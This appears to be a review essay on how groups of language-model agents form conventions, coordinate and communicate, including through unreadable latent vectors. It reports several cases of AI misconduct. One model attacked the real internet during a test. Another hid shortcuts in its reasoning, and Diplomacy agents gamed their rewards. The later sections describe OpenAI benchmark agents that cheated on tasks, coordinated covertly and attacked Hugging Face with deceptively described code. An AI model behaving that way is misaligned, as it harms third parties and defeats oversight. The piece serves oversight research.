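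*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reduces the agent further, to two error rates. In the classic version of the game, a speaker offers a word. A listener who already has the word drops all its others, and one who doesn't adds it to a list. A language model sometimes makes the error of rejecting a word it already has, which leaves the lists unchanged, or of accepting a word it doesn't have and discarding its own list. The paper cites a study of agents on a grid, in which rewording the prompt changed the agents' parameters but left the group's behaviour much the same.

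These findings are good evidence that a group of opaque models can have an explainable mechanism, but weaker evidence for conversable complexity, because the researchers didn't learn any of them by conversing with the agents. The game allows each agent only a few actions, so it is readable for much the same reason as a cellular automaton.

### How a few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention is. They gave every agent a memory in which everyone had always played the same letter, then added a "committed minority" of agents that always played the other one. If the minority was large enough, everyone else switched; otherwise, the group remained mixed.

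The share of committed agents needed to overturn a consensus depended on the model and on which letter the majority was using. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent (2%) was enough to overturn a consensus on the weaker letter. Llama 2 needed 67%. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned a consensus on Q without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%.

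In these experiments any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that who meets whom also affects how the group reaches agreement and how vulnerable it is. A developer who wants to know how easily a few agents could sway a group therefore has to test the group in the arrangement people will use.

### Memetic drift

A bias helps to explain which name wins, but groups also agree when there is no bias. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, explains this with a model in which each agent has a probability of using each name. A speaker picks a name according to its own probabilities, and the listener shifts its probabilities towards the name it heard:

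x′ = (1 − α)x + αy.

Here x is the listener's old probability for a name, x′ is the new one, and y is 1 if the speaker used that name and 0 if it didn't. The parameter α measures how strongly one message affects the listener.

Suppose that three agents, A, B and C, are each equally likely to use "Cat" or "Dog", and that α is 0.2. One round might go like this:

1. A happens to say "Cat" to B. B's probability of saying "Cat" rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.
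2. B says "Cat" to C, which now had a 60% chance of happening. C also rises to 0.6.
3. C says "Cat" to A, and A rises to 0.6.

All three agents now favour "Cat", although none had any reason to. The chance of this sequence was 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18%, and the same sequence with "Dog" was equally likely. If the agents had sent their exact probabilities instead of a single word, every message would have been "50% each" and nothing would have changed. The agreement comes from the randomness of choosing one word and from other agents treating that word as evidence.

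Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with genetic drift, in which a gene spreads through a population by luck. A slight bias competes with the luck. If N is the number of agents, m the number of names in each message and h the strength of the bias, the favoured name wins with a probability of approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α)).

A bias of h = 0.01 raises the chance of saying "Cat" from 50% to 50.25%. With single-name messages and α = 0.2, "Cat" then wins about 60% of the time in a group of 8 agents and almost always in a group of 800. Experiments with GPT-4o showed the same pattern, as the winner varied from run to run with 8 agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800.

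The larger group is easier to predict, which is the opposite of what the claimed trade-off would suggest. Tanaka's equation also explains the mechanism in one line, though it doesn't explain how a language model comes to behave as if it followed the equation.

Tanaka's theory also predicts that the number of interactions needed for agreement grows with the square of the group's size, and the results for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both close to this. A group ten times as large would therefore need about a hundred times as many interactions, or ten times as many per agent. Ashery and colleagues, however, found that larger groups needed about the same number of rounds. This may be because their agents earned points, remembered only five interactions and usually switched after a mismatch, so the scaling law seems to depend on the rules of the game.

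Tanaka concludes that when a group of agents agrees on an answer, their agreement alone is not evidence that they reasoned their way to it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact law.

### Testing whether a group is more than its members

Agreement is a simple kind of collective behaviour. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for a more demanding kind, in which agents complement each other. The method, information decomposition, divides what two agents' current actions reveal about the future into four parts:

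total = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergy.

Redundant information is available from either agent alone, and synergy is available only from both together. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and the result is the exclusive-or of their choices, as in Rule 90. One choice gives no information about the result, but the two together determine it, so the synergy is 1 bit and the other three parts are zero.

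In Riedl's experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents never write to each other, which makes it easier to tell coordination from copying. Their only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better by taking different roles.

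Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained the rules and a recommendation to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Did three agents' guesses help predict the group's next error? |
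|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | No (p = 0.97) |
| Persona | 44% | No (p = 0.85) |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | Yes (p = 3.5 × 10^−14) |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. Chance alone would make about 5% of groups look significant.

Riedl also tested for synergy in the whole group by checking whether the group's current error predicts its next error better than the summed separate contributions of the individual guesses do. Only 3.5% of groups passed individually, fewer than expected by chance. The pooled results were significant for every prompt, so the evidence at this level is for an average tendency that is hard to see in any one group.

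The ranking of the groups by synergy depends on the method. In the table, the most predictable groups were the least likely to show synergy between pairs, which would suggest a trade-off. But when Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and compared the groups with simple agents that all follow the same search procedure, only the groups that thought about others showed significant synergy.

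The prompts made no significant difference to how often groups found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. Riedl concludes that a good group needs complementary roles as well as a common aim. The result comes from one game. A smaller model, Llama 8B, mostly failed to coordinate.

### A simulated society and its historian

These games are easy to analyse because the agents can do so little. *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a much richer world in which agents move around a grid, gather and trade energy, send messages and reproduce. Energy is scarce and every agent eventually dies, but agents can leave behind texts for others to find and modify. The models' weights never change, so anything the society learns over generations has to be in what the agents write.

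The records are too long for people to read in full, so the researchers use an "AI Anthropologist", a set of language-model procedures that labels what agents do, identifies groups, and traces how one text led to another. Najarro and colleagues compare it to an ethnographer who lives among the people being studied, but it only reads the simulation's logs, so its interpretations can't affect what the agents do.

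The researchers report cooperative norms, division of labour, attempts at government, and families of texts that branched as agents built on earlier ones. They traced differences between runs to particular inventions and forms of organisation. This is an example of the stigmergic channel, and it comes closest to what Najarro and colleagues have in mind.

The claim that agents tried to set up a government is also harder to check than the naming game results. Ashery and colleagues could rerun an agent with the same memory thousands of times and measure how often it chose M. The claim about government depends on how the observer understands government, and here the observer is itself a language model. The researchers have released their code and data, so others can compare the model's account with the logs.

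### Reading the transcripts of Diplomacy players

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested such readings more thoroughly in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using the board game Diplomacy. Its seven players compete for territory while negotiating, forming alliances and sometimes betraying each other. The researchers trained a large Qwen model to play and used two methods to find out how training had changed its behaviour.

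The first method applied sparse autoencoders to a different model, Gemma 3. The researchers ran the transcripts through Gemma and recorded which of about 262,000 features became active. They looked for features that grew more or less common during training, and had a language model group similar ones. The features describe what Gemma picks up from the text, not what the Qwen player computes. In the second method, language models summarised the transcripts and suggested what had changed.

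Both methods produced hypotheses, for example that the player increasingly wrote like Napoleon. Three developers of the training environment judged whether each hypothesis was worth pursuing. Language models and 32 people then tried to tell which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to help them.

| Source of the hypothesis | Developers' average rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | Significantly helped model judges | Improved people's accuracy |
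|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The experts gave the highest ratings to the hypotheses that helped least. The test put the summaries at some disadvantage, because they describe strategies that develop over a whole game and the excerpts were only 250 tokens long. Even so, the result shows that an explanation can seem useful to people who know the system well without helping anyone recognise the behaviour. Some hypotheses made people less accurate. One about negotiating in foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, partly because several of the excerpts contained no such behaviour.

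Yan and colleagues also gave an untrained model ten of the behaviours they had found as advice. Its average score over ten games was 43.65, compared with 38.20 without the advice, an improvement of 14.2%. The test is small and doesn't show which pieces of advice helped.

The transcripts also revealed problems with the training. In an unsuccessful run, the player never learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. The corresponding feature distinguished this run from a successful one at step 6, three steps before their scores diverged. In the successful run, the player began to send duplicate messages, because each message earned a small reward. It also began to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no reward.

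### What an agent's own account is worth

Asking agents to explain themselves is the most distinctive part of the case for conversable complexity, but also the least reliable. Najarro and colleagues acknowledge that models can give misleading accounts of their reasoning and tend to tell people what they want to hear. They also cite evidence that models have some real ability to report on their internal states, though it is limited and depends on context.

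The reasons that agents write in the group experiments don't always show what caused their choices. Ashery and colleagues told their agents to give a letter before a reason, so that the written reasoning couldn't influence the choice. One of Riedl's agents defended its guess with "In my experience (whether it's corraling cattle or wrangling numbers)", although that experience was only part of a persona that somebody had written for it.

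The reasoning a model writes before it acts can also mislead. Pierucci and colleagues discuss a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, although a configuration error had given it access to the real internet. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic later warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

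Training can make the written record less informative. Google reported in October 2026 that when a training run accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Double opacity

Even an honest and complete transcript has a limit, because it records a message but not the message's effect on the agent that receives it. Pierucci and colleagues describe the process as a chain,

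message → internal state of the receiver → action,

in which an observer can read the message and see the action but not the state between them. Suppose that an agent writes "clean up the shared folder". One receiver deletes temporary files, while another, with a different history, deletes everything. Anyone can read the instruction, but reading it won't tell them which of these will happen.

They call the combined problem "double opacity". The number of agents and interactions makes it hard to follow how a collective result came about, and some of the internal states that matter may be xeno-representations, which match no human concept. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, express a similar worry with the phrase "black boxes within black boxes". They add that interaction makes it harder to establish causes,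 because changing one agent also changes what all the others experience.

An ordinary unmeasured state would be enough to make the receiver's response unpredictable. The objection therefore doesn't depend on xeno-representations, which nobody has shown to drive behaviour in a group of agents.

How much it matters to understand agents' internal states depends on the question. Tanaka predicted how quickly groups agree without knowing those states, because the differences between individual responses averaged out. An average is less useful for predicting whether one agent in a thousand will delete a folder.

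Messages may also become less readable. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents began by communicating in human language but drifted from normal usage once training rewarded them only for completing a task. Engineers can also let models exchange internal vectors of numbers instead of words.

### Combining the channels

Najarro and colleagues reply that researchers should treat agents' writing as evidence and compare it with evidence from the other channels. If a transcript suggests that a message changed an agent's plan, a researcher can delete the message, replay the episode many times and see whether the plan still changes. Tools such as sparse autoencoders could then show what the message changed inside the model.

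Few studies of groups have gone that far. Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025), in *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, observe that existing work documents how groups of agents fail without explaining why. They propose tracing a failure from one model to the next. For example, researchers could find an attention head that copies a harmful suggestion from another agent's message, then weaken that head's effect. This is a research plan, and the example is hypothetical.

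Combining channels helps only if they don't all go wrong in the same way. A false statement in an agent's explanation can pass into another model's summary of it, so the two are not independent. Yan and colleagues reduced this risk by using judges from three model families and testing some of their hypotheses on people. They also checked the duplicate diary entries with a keyword search, which showed the same rise late in training without relying on any model's interpretation of the text.

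## Experiments that replace written messages with internal states

People can read what agents tell each other only because engineers have the agents write in words. Copies of one language model can also exchange the numbers they compute internally, which researchers call latent communication. If groups that do this perform much better than groups that write, then keeping a group's messages readable limits its capability. Comparing the two is a fairly direct test of the weak claim, because the models and tasks can stay the same while only the medium changes.

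### What the agents send

A model that reads text first looks up each token in a table of vectors, called embeddings. Its layers turn each embedding into a series of further vectors, called hidden states, and the last of these sets the probability of every possible next token. Normally the model then picks one token, and an agent that reads it has to start again from that token's embedding. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveys 18 ways to skip this step. Most of them send one of three things:

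- **Averaged word vectors.** If the sender's next word is 70% likely to be "left" and 30% likely to be "right", it sends 0.7 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "right". A written message would contain only one of the two words.
- **Hidden states.** The sender passes on vectors from one of its layers, and the receiver takes them in where it would normally take embeddings.
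- **Stored attention memory.** A model stores the keys and values from its attention heads in a "KV cache" so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The receiver puts the sender's cache in front of its own. Its attention heads can then look up the sender's tokens as if it had read them itself.

Hidden states need some conversion before they work as inputs. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *StateBridge* that the last layer's vectors in Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, are about 140 times as long as embeddings. Their method, which requires no training, takes the vectors for the last 64 tokens of the sender's message and rotates them to line up with those tokens' embeddings. It then shrinks each vector to a normal length and moves it 30% of the way towards the nearest embedding.

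*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Interlat, a method that trains a small network to do the conversion instead. Without this network, the receiver's success rate on household tasks fell from about 70% to 4%.

### How much a vector can hold

A token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most log2(150,000), or about 17 bits. A hidden state of Qwen3-4B consists of 2,560 numbers, which at 16 bits each can hold 40,960 bits, as much as about 2,400 tokens. Peng and colleagues calculate that 64 written tokens carry at most about 1,100 bits, while 64 vectors the size of that hidden state could hold about 2.6 million bits.

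*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), gives a more cautious estimate. They assume a vector is a combination of 2,560 independent meanings, each of which is present, absent or reversed. Each meaning then carries log2(3), or about 1.58 bits, so the vector carries about 4,060 bits, or 236 times as much as one token.

Both figures are upper limits on how much a message could contain. The last few digits of each number may not affect what the receiver does, and a sender using words can convey more by writing a longer message.

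Compression experiments suggest that agents use only a small part of the space in these messages. Du and colleagues shortened Interlat's messages from about 440 vectors to 8. On familiar tasks, the receiver succeeded 62.1% of the time with no message, 70.5% with the full message and 66.4% with the short one, so about 2% of the vectors preserved about half of the benefit. Li, An and Du (2026) found in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* that compressed KV caches matched or beat complete ones on several benchmarks.

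### Results against text

Zou and colleagues' system, LatentMAS, passes KV caches between agents. In its sequential form, a planner, critic, refiner and solver work one after another. Each of the first three feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, typically 40 to 80 times, then passes on its cache. Only the solver writes text. In the hierarchical form, specialists in maths, science and code report to a summariser.

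Zou and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on nine benchmarks in maths, science, medicine and programming, and reported two smaller sets of results for Llama models. LatentMAS produced 70.8% fewer tokens in its sequential form and 83.7% fewer in its hierarchical form than the same agents did when writing to each other, and it ran about four times as fast. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the 8-billion-parameter agents used 860 tokens instead of 2,324, and their accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.8%.

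They report average accuracy gains over text of 2.8% in the sequential form and 4.6% in the hierarchical one. Their headline figure of 14.6% is the gain over a single model. The accuracies in their tables suggest a smaller advantage over text. For the Qwen3 models, it averages about 1.5 percentage points in the sequential form and 0.8 in the hierarchical one.

Interlat has one agent that plans and another that acts. Du and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and compared it with actors trained on complete written plans. With Qwen2.5-7B, Interlat succeeded on 70.5% of familiar tasks and 65.4% of new ones, compared with 67.1% and 64.9% for written plans. With Llama 3.1-8B, it had a 1.4-point advantage on familiar tasks and almost no advantage on new ones. With a model of half a billion parameters, the advantage was 3.3 points on familiar tasks and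 6.7 on new ones. On the competition problems in MATH, written plans did better overall (38.4% compared with 36.9%), though Interlat did slightly better on the hardest level.

The paper also reports a 24-fold speed-up for 8-vector messages over Interlat's own full-length ones, which took 9.19 seconds to produce. This figure therefore doesn't measure the time saved over text.

StateBridge has the most consistent accuracy gains. Peng and colleagues used the same four roles as LatentMAS and averaged the scores over five benchmarks for the first two models and eight for the others:

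| Model | One model alone | Text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 71.8 | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |

StateBridge scored 2.8 to 4.1 points higher than text messages on average, but lower on GSM8K with the two larger Qwen models. It saves little writing, because the sender still has to write its message in words before StateBridge can extract the vectors. LatentMAS scored lower than text on the two models its developers hadn't used, and on OLMo3 it scored far lower than one model working alone.

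The text scores for Qwen3-4B and 8B are identical to those Zou and colleagues published, so they are probably from the same runs and shouldn't count as a second measurement. Some of the text systems also performed poorly. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Qwen3-32B scored 86.0% alone and 77.0% with text messages from other agents. StateBridge scored 87.3%, about ten points higher than text but only 1.3 points higher than the model alone.

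### Signalling and listening

A higher score doesn't show that the receiver used what was in the message. Researchers who study small agents that invent their own signals ran into this problem years earlier. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. Positive signalling means that the message depends on what the sender has observed or intends to do, and positive listening means that the message changes the receiver's behaviour. The first can occur without the second, as when a smoke alarm goes off in an empty house.

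Signalling is easier to detect than listening, since it only requires a correlation between messages and the sender's situation. But *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that the receiver could ignore even an informative message. To show that the receiver is listening, researchers have to change the message and see whether the receiver acts differently.

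A KV cache adds hundreds of entries to the receiving language model's attention memory, which could help or harm the model whatever the entries contain. Even a strong response to the message therefore doesn't show that the model used its contents.

### Swapping in the wrong message

In July 2026, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separated the two effects in LatentMAS. They kept the receiver, its prompt and its question the same, and changed only the message at the moment of handover. The receiver got either no message, the message made for its question, or one of similar length that the same sender had made for a different question in the same test. The total effect of the real message is then an exact sum:

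real − none = (wrong − none) + (real − wrong).

The first term on the right is the effect of having any message of that kind. The second is the value of the content. These are the results in percentage points of accuracy:

| Test and model | Real − none | Wrong − none | Real − wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
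| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

The first column shows almost no effect of the messages for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K because having a message lowered the receiver's score by about six points and the right content raised it by about five. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the messages produced a large gain, but a message about a different problem produced more than half of that gain for the smaller model and about four-fifths for the larger one. Perhaps any worked mathematics in the cache puts the receiver in a better state for doing more of it.

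Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write a latent message to itself, using the same amount of computation. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, this worked at least as well as the sender's message, so a second agent wasn't needed to supply the useful content. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the sender's message was better by 10 points (95% interval 2.5 to 20).

The samples are small. The MATH-500 results come from 60 questions for the smaller model and 40 for the larger, so one question changes a score by about two percentage points. The value of the content was clearly above zero for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K and MATH-500, but not for either model on ARC-Challenge, a grade-school science test.

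### When the receiver needs the message

A larger audit in August found even less use of the cache's content on ordinary tests. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave LatentMAS 500 questions per condition and repeated each condition five times. Swapping in the wrong cache changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and test. They chose that margin in advance because Zou and colleagues had reported a 2.8-point gain over text.

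On MedQA, replacing the whole cache with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered the score by only 0.4. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B scored higher with zeros (95.8%) than with the real cache (88.3%).

One reason is that the receiver can also see the question. No LatentMAS agent except the last chooses words at random, so the model's weights and the text each of these agents receives completely determine its cache. The cache can save the receiver some work, but it can contain only facts that the question, the agents' instructions and the model's own knowledge already supply.

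Cheng and colleagues therefore built a task in which only the sender saw four pairings of nonsense words, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel", and the receiver had to choose which of four words went with a given one. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B was correct every time. With a cache from a list that couldn't answer the question, it was correct 23 to 25% of the time, which is about chance. With a cache swapped in from another question, the receiver gave the answer that matched that question's list in about 64% of cases.

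So latent messages can carry facts that receivers can use, but two other published methods did poorly on the same task. With KVComm, which sends only some layers of the cache, accuracy rose from about 23% with the wrong cache to 32% with the right one. C2C, which translates one model's cache for a different model, showed no detectable transfer in the one configuration tested.

Every model scored nearly perfectly when the facts were placed in the receiver's prompt as text. Cheng and colleagues included this condition to check that the task was solvable, and they warn against using it to judge whether text or vectors work better. It does show that vectors could hardly have outperformed text on this task.

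In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) split the two facts needed to answer each of a set of real science questions between two agents, and found that the content of the agents' messages strongly affected accuracy. Their models write by repeatedly revising a whole passage, and trained converters passed messages of four vectors between them. The receiver was right 72.6% of the time with no message, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with the wrong ones. A single message sent just before the answer gave 87.8% accuracy, which was better than four exchanges along the way. They did not test text messages for comparison.

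These audits cast more doubt on Zou and colleagues' explanation for their gains than on the gains themselves. Zou and colleagues credited the lossless transfer of "latent thoughts", but on the tests they used, the particular thoughts made little difference. Neither audit compared LatentMAS with a text system, so LatentMAS may still be faster and slightly more accurate. But if its advantage doesn't come from content that words leave out, engineers may be able to get it in a text system too, for example by changing the prompts.

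Zou and colleagues tried replacing only the latent messages with text. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.8% to 85.5%, but that version passed on only the last 128 tokens of each message. Their ordinary text system, which had no such limit, scored 92.3%.

### Turning vectors back into words

Switching to latent messages would reduce readability less if people could translate them. Zou and colleagues offer a "debug mode", in which each agent writes a text response alongside its latent one, from the same prompt and incoming cache. In a test on 100 GSM8K problems, the text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong.

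This text is a second answer to the same prompt, not a translation of the vectors. The match could arise because both fail on hard problems. The text may still help an engineer find where a calculation went wrong, but it would be a poor way to check whether the vectors contained something that the text didn't.

Peng and colleagues came closer to translating internal states into words. In a single medical example, the planner wrote a 185-token plan, and the critic had to restate it using only the last 16 of StateBridge's vectors. The critic recovered the diagnosis, the main symptoms and the fact that the plan ruled out other diseases. It also wrote "koilonychia", a medical term for a nail deformity, where the plan had said "flat nails".

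Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the vectors carried more than the last 16 words. But those words included the diagnosis, Plummer-Vinson syndrome, and koilonychia is a well-known sign of it, so the critic could have filled in much of the plan from medical knowledge. Measuring how much of a plan survives in the vectors would require repeating the test on many plans, with details the critic couldn't guess. With 128 vectors, the critic mostly copied out part of the plan.

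Other studies have recovered only the subject of a message. *HyLaT* (2026) describes agents that combine text with vectors. Their messages from five datasets formed separate clusters by subject, though nobody had labelled them. Du and colleagues found similar clusters. Researchers could try natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's activity in prose, on latent messages, but these autoencoders also invent details.

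Experimenters can learn something about a message without translating it. When Gazzaev and colleagues changed one fact in the sender's table, the receiver's answer changed to match in every case. This shows what the message conveyed about that fact, but experimenters must already suspect what a message contains to know which fact to change.

### The price of text so far

On these tests, agents that exchange written messages usually score zero to five percentage points lower than agents that exchange vectors, and sometimes they score higher. The difference in speed is larger, since LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as its text version. Even the accuracy gap is probably an overestimate of the accuracy lost by using text, because some of the text systems did worse than a single model.

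Keeping messages in text might sacrifice more accuracy on harder problems. Some of StateBridge's largest gains over text were on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, where Qwen3-8B improved from 43.4% to 52.5% and Qwen3-32B from 58.3% to 64.1%. Results on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, are much less informative because each year's set has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, the text systems mostly scored above 90% already, which left little room to improve.

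The models are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters. A larger model has longer vectors, which could make words more of a bottleneck, but it may also be better at deciding what to write down. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger. They also don't cover long projects in which agents use tools and learn things that the others don't know. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that messages would matter most in such projects, whether sent as text or as internal states.

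These results provide little evidence for or against the strong claim. Four agents that each act once, in sequence, have little opportunity for emergent complexity, and the researchers measured only whether the final answers were right.

Developers may be able to pass internal states between models and still keep a written record. StateBridge's sender writes an ordinary message before the method extracts the vectors, so an operator could store the text without losing the gain in accuracy. The text would be a less reliable record than usual, because the receiver acts on the vectors and does not receive the text.

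## Reconstructions of what large agent populations did

Even when agents write everything in words, someone has to reconstruct what happened from the text. In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the rules and could rerun a game. Outside the laboratory, investigators usually arrive after the event and have to use records that were not meant for them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and by July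 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They divided up the work without any human assigning them roles. A few coordinators sent out assignments, other agents passed parts of these on, and the agents came to use words such as HOLD and VETO to settle who could change what the group shared. About 700 agents joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how their tasks were scored.

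### The cost of reading the transcripts

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them work in its offices for six days over three visits. They had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, a person who read 300 tokens a minute for eight hours every working day would need about 70 years to read them all. By the last visit, OpenAI allowed 400 million tokens a minute, and at that rate AI models could process the same amount in under seven minutes.

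The investigators therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

Wijk and colleagues call these analysis agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when making a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. When one described an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, its write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review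 the case, and it suggested that, because other agents had approved the behaviour, the first might have made it sound too serious.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol also created a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it and the investigators were relying on it to report its own copies' misconduct. They didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no person could have covered this much text in six days.

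### An agent mistaken for a phase of a project

The messages were hard to follow even though they used English words. The first one on the main message board was a request for help that ended in `NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. The agent wanted ideas because nothing else in the program it was attacking used, or "consumed", the output of the flaw it had to exploit. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared context that human readers lacked, because they were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

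The investigators misunderstood some words, including PHASEONE, which appeared in both the agents' messages and their reasoning. Although the investigators could read these messages during their first two visits, they thought the word meant a phase of one of the group's large projects. They learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Agents often named themselves after their tasks, and this one had to attack a program with "PhaseOne" in its name. The word usually referred to PHASEONE[big] (OpenAI redacted the second half of the name), one of the group's main organisers, which sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active.

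The agents also had trouble with names. On July 13, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted response. At least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures that day to prove who they were, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

### How complete the record was

On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later found three more, then traced 25% of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. The selected transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

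OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with 100 messages. This time an analysis agent traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them. For another six, it identified only the agent responsible, in several cases because the transcript had a gap or ended too early. It could not trace the remaining message.

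They conclude that the agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of it. With 93 exact matches in a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%. A separate estimate found that 3 to 4% of activity was lost when the agents' software containers restarted, which is consistent with the result from the sample.

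Even an unreliable assistant can be useful for tracing messages, because finding one message in billions of tokens takes a long time, but a person can check a proposed match by looking at it. Checking an assistant's summary of why an agent did something is much harder, because it may require reading most of the transcript.

The investigators also had to reconstruct the order of events, because the transcripts gave only each agent's start and stop times. They estimated the times of other events from moments when an agent happened to see the time. To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Agents had also deliberately falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

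### What the transcripts explained

Despite these problems, the investigators could explain some of the group's behaviour in detail, such as the spread of personal mailboxes. At first, agents put their messages in one shared list. On the evening of July 9, an agent set up a mailbox for itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the shared list too long, wrote in its reasoning that it might introduce a new convention, and asked others to put their replies in its own mailbox. The investigators think it hadn't seen the earlier attempt.

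Other agents began making mailboxes too. Seven minutes after one new mailbox appeared, another agent looked at it, reasoned that a mailbox would hold fewer entries than the main list, and made its own. By the end of July 13, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

The mailbox convention is an example of emergent complexity, because nobody had given it to the agents and a mailbox is useless until others write to it. How it spread is also fairly clear, since the record contains both what an agent saw and its stated reason for copying it. Ashery and colleagues, by contrast, needed thousands of repeated trials to explain why agents in the naming game settled on one letter. But the mailbox history covers only one convention, and the investigators could reconstruct it only because they had transcripts from both the agents that wrote messages and those that read them.

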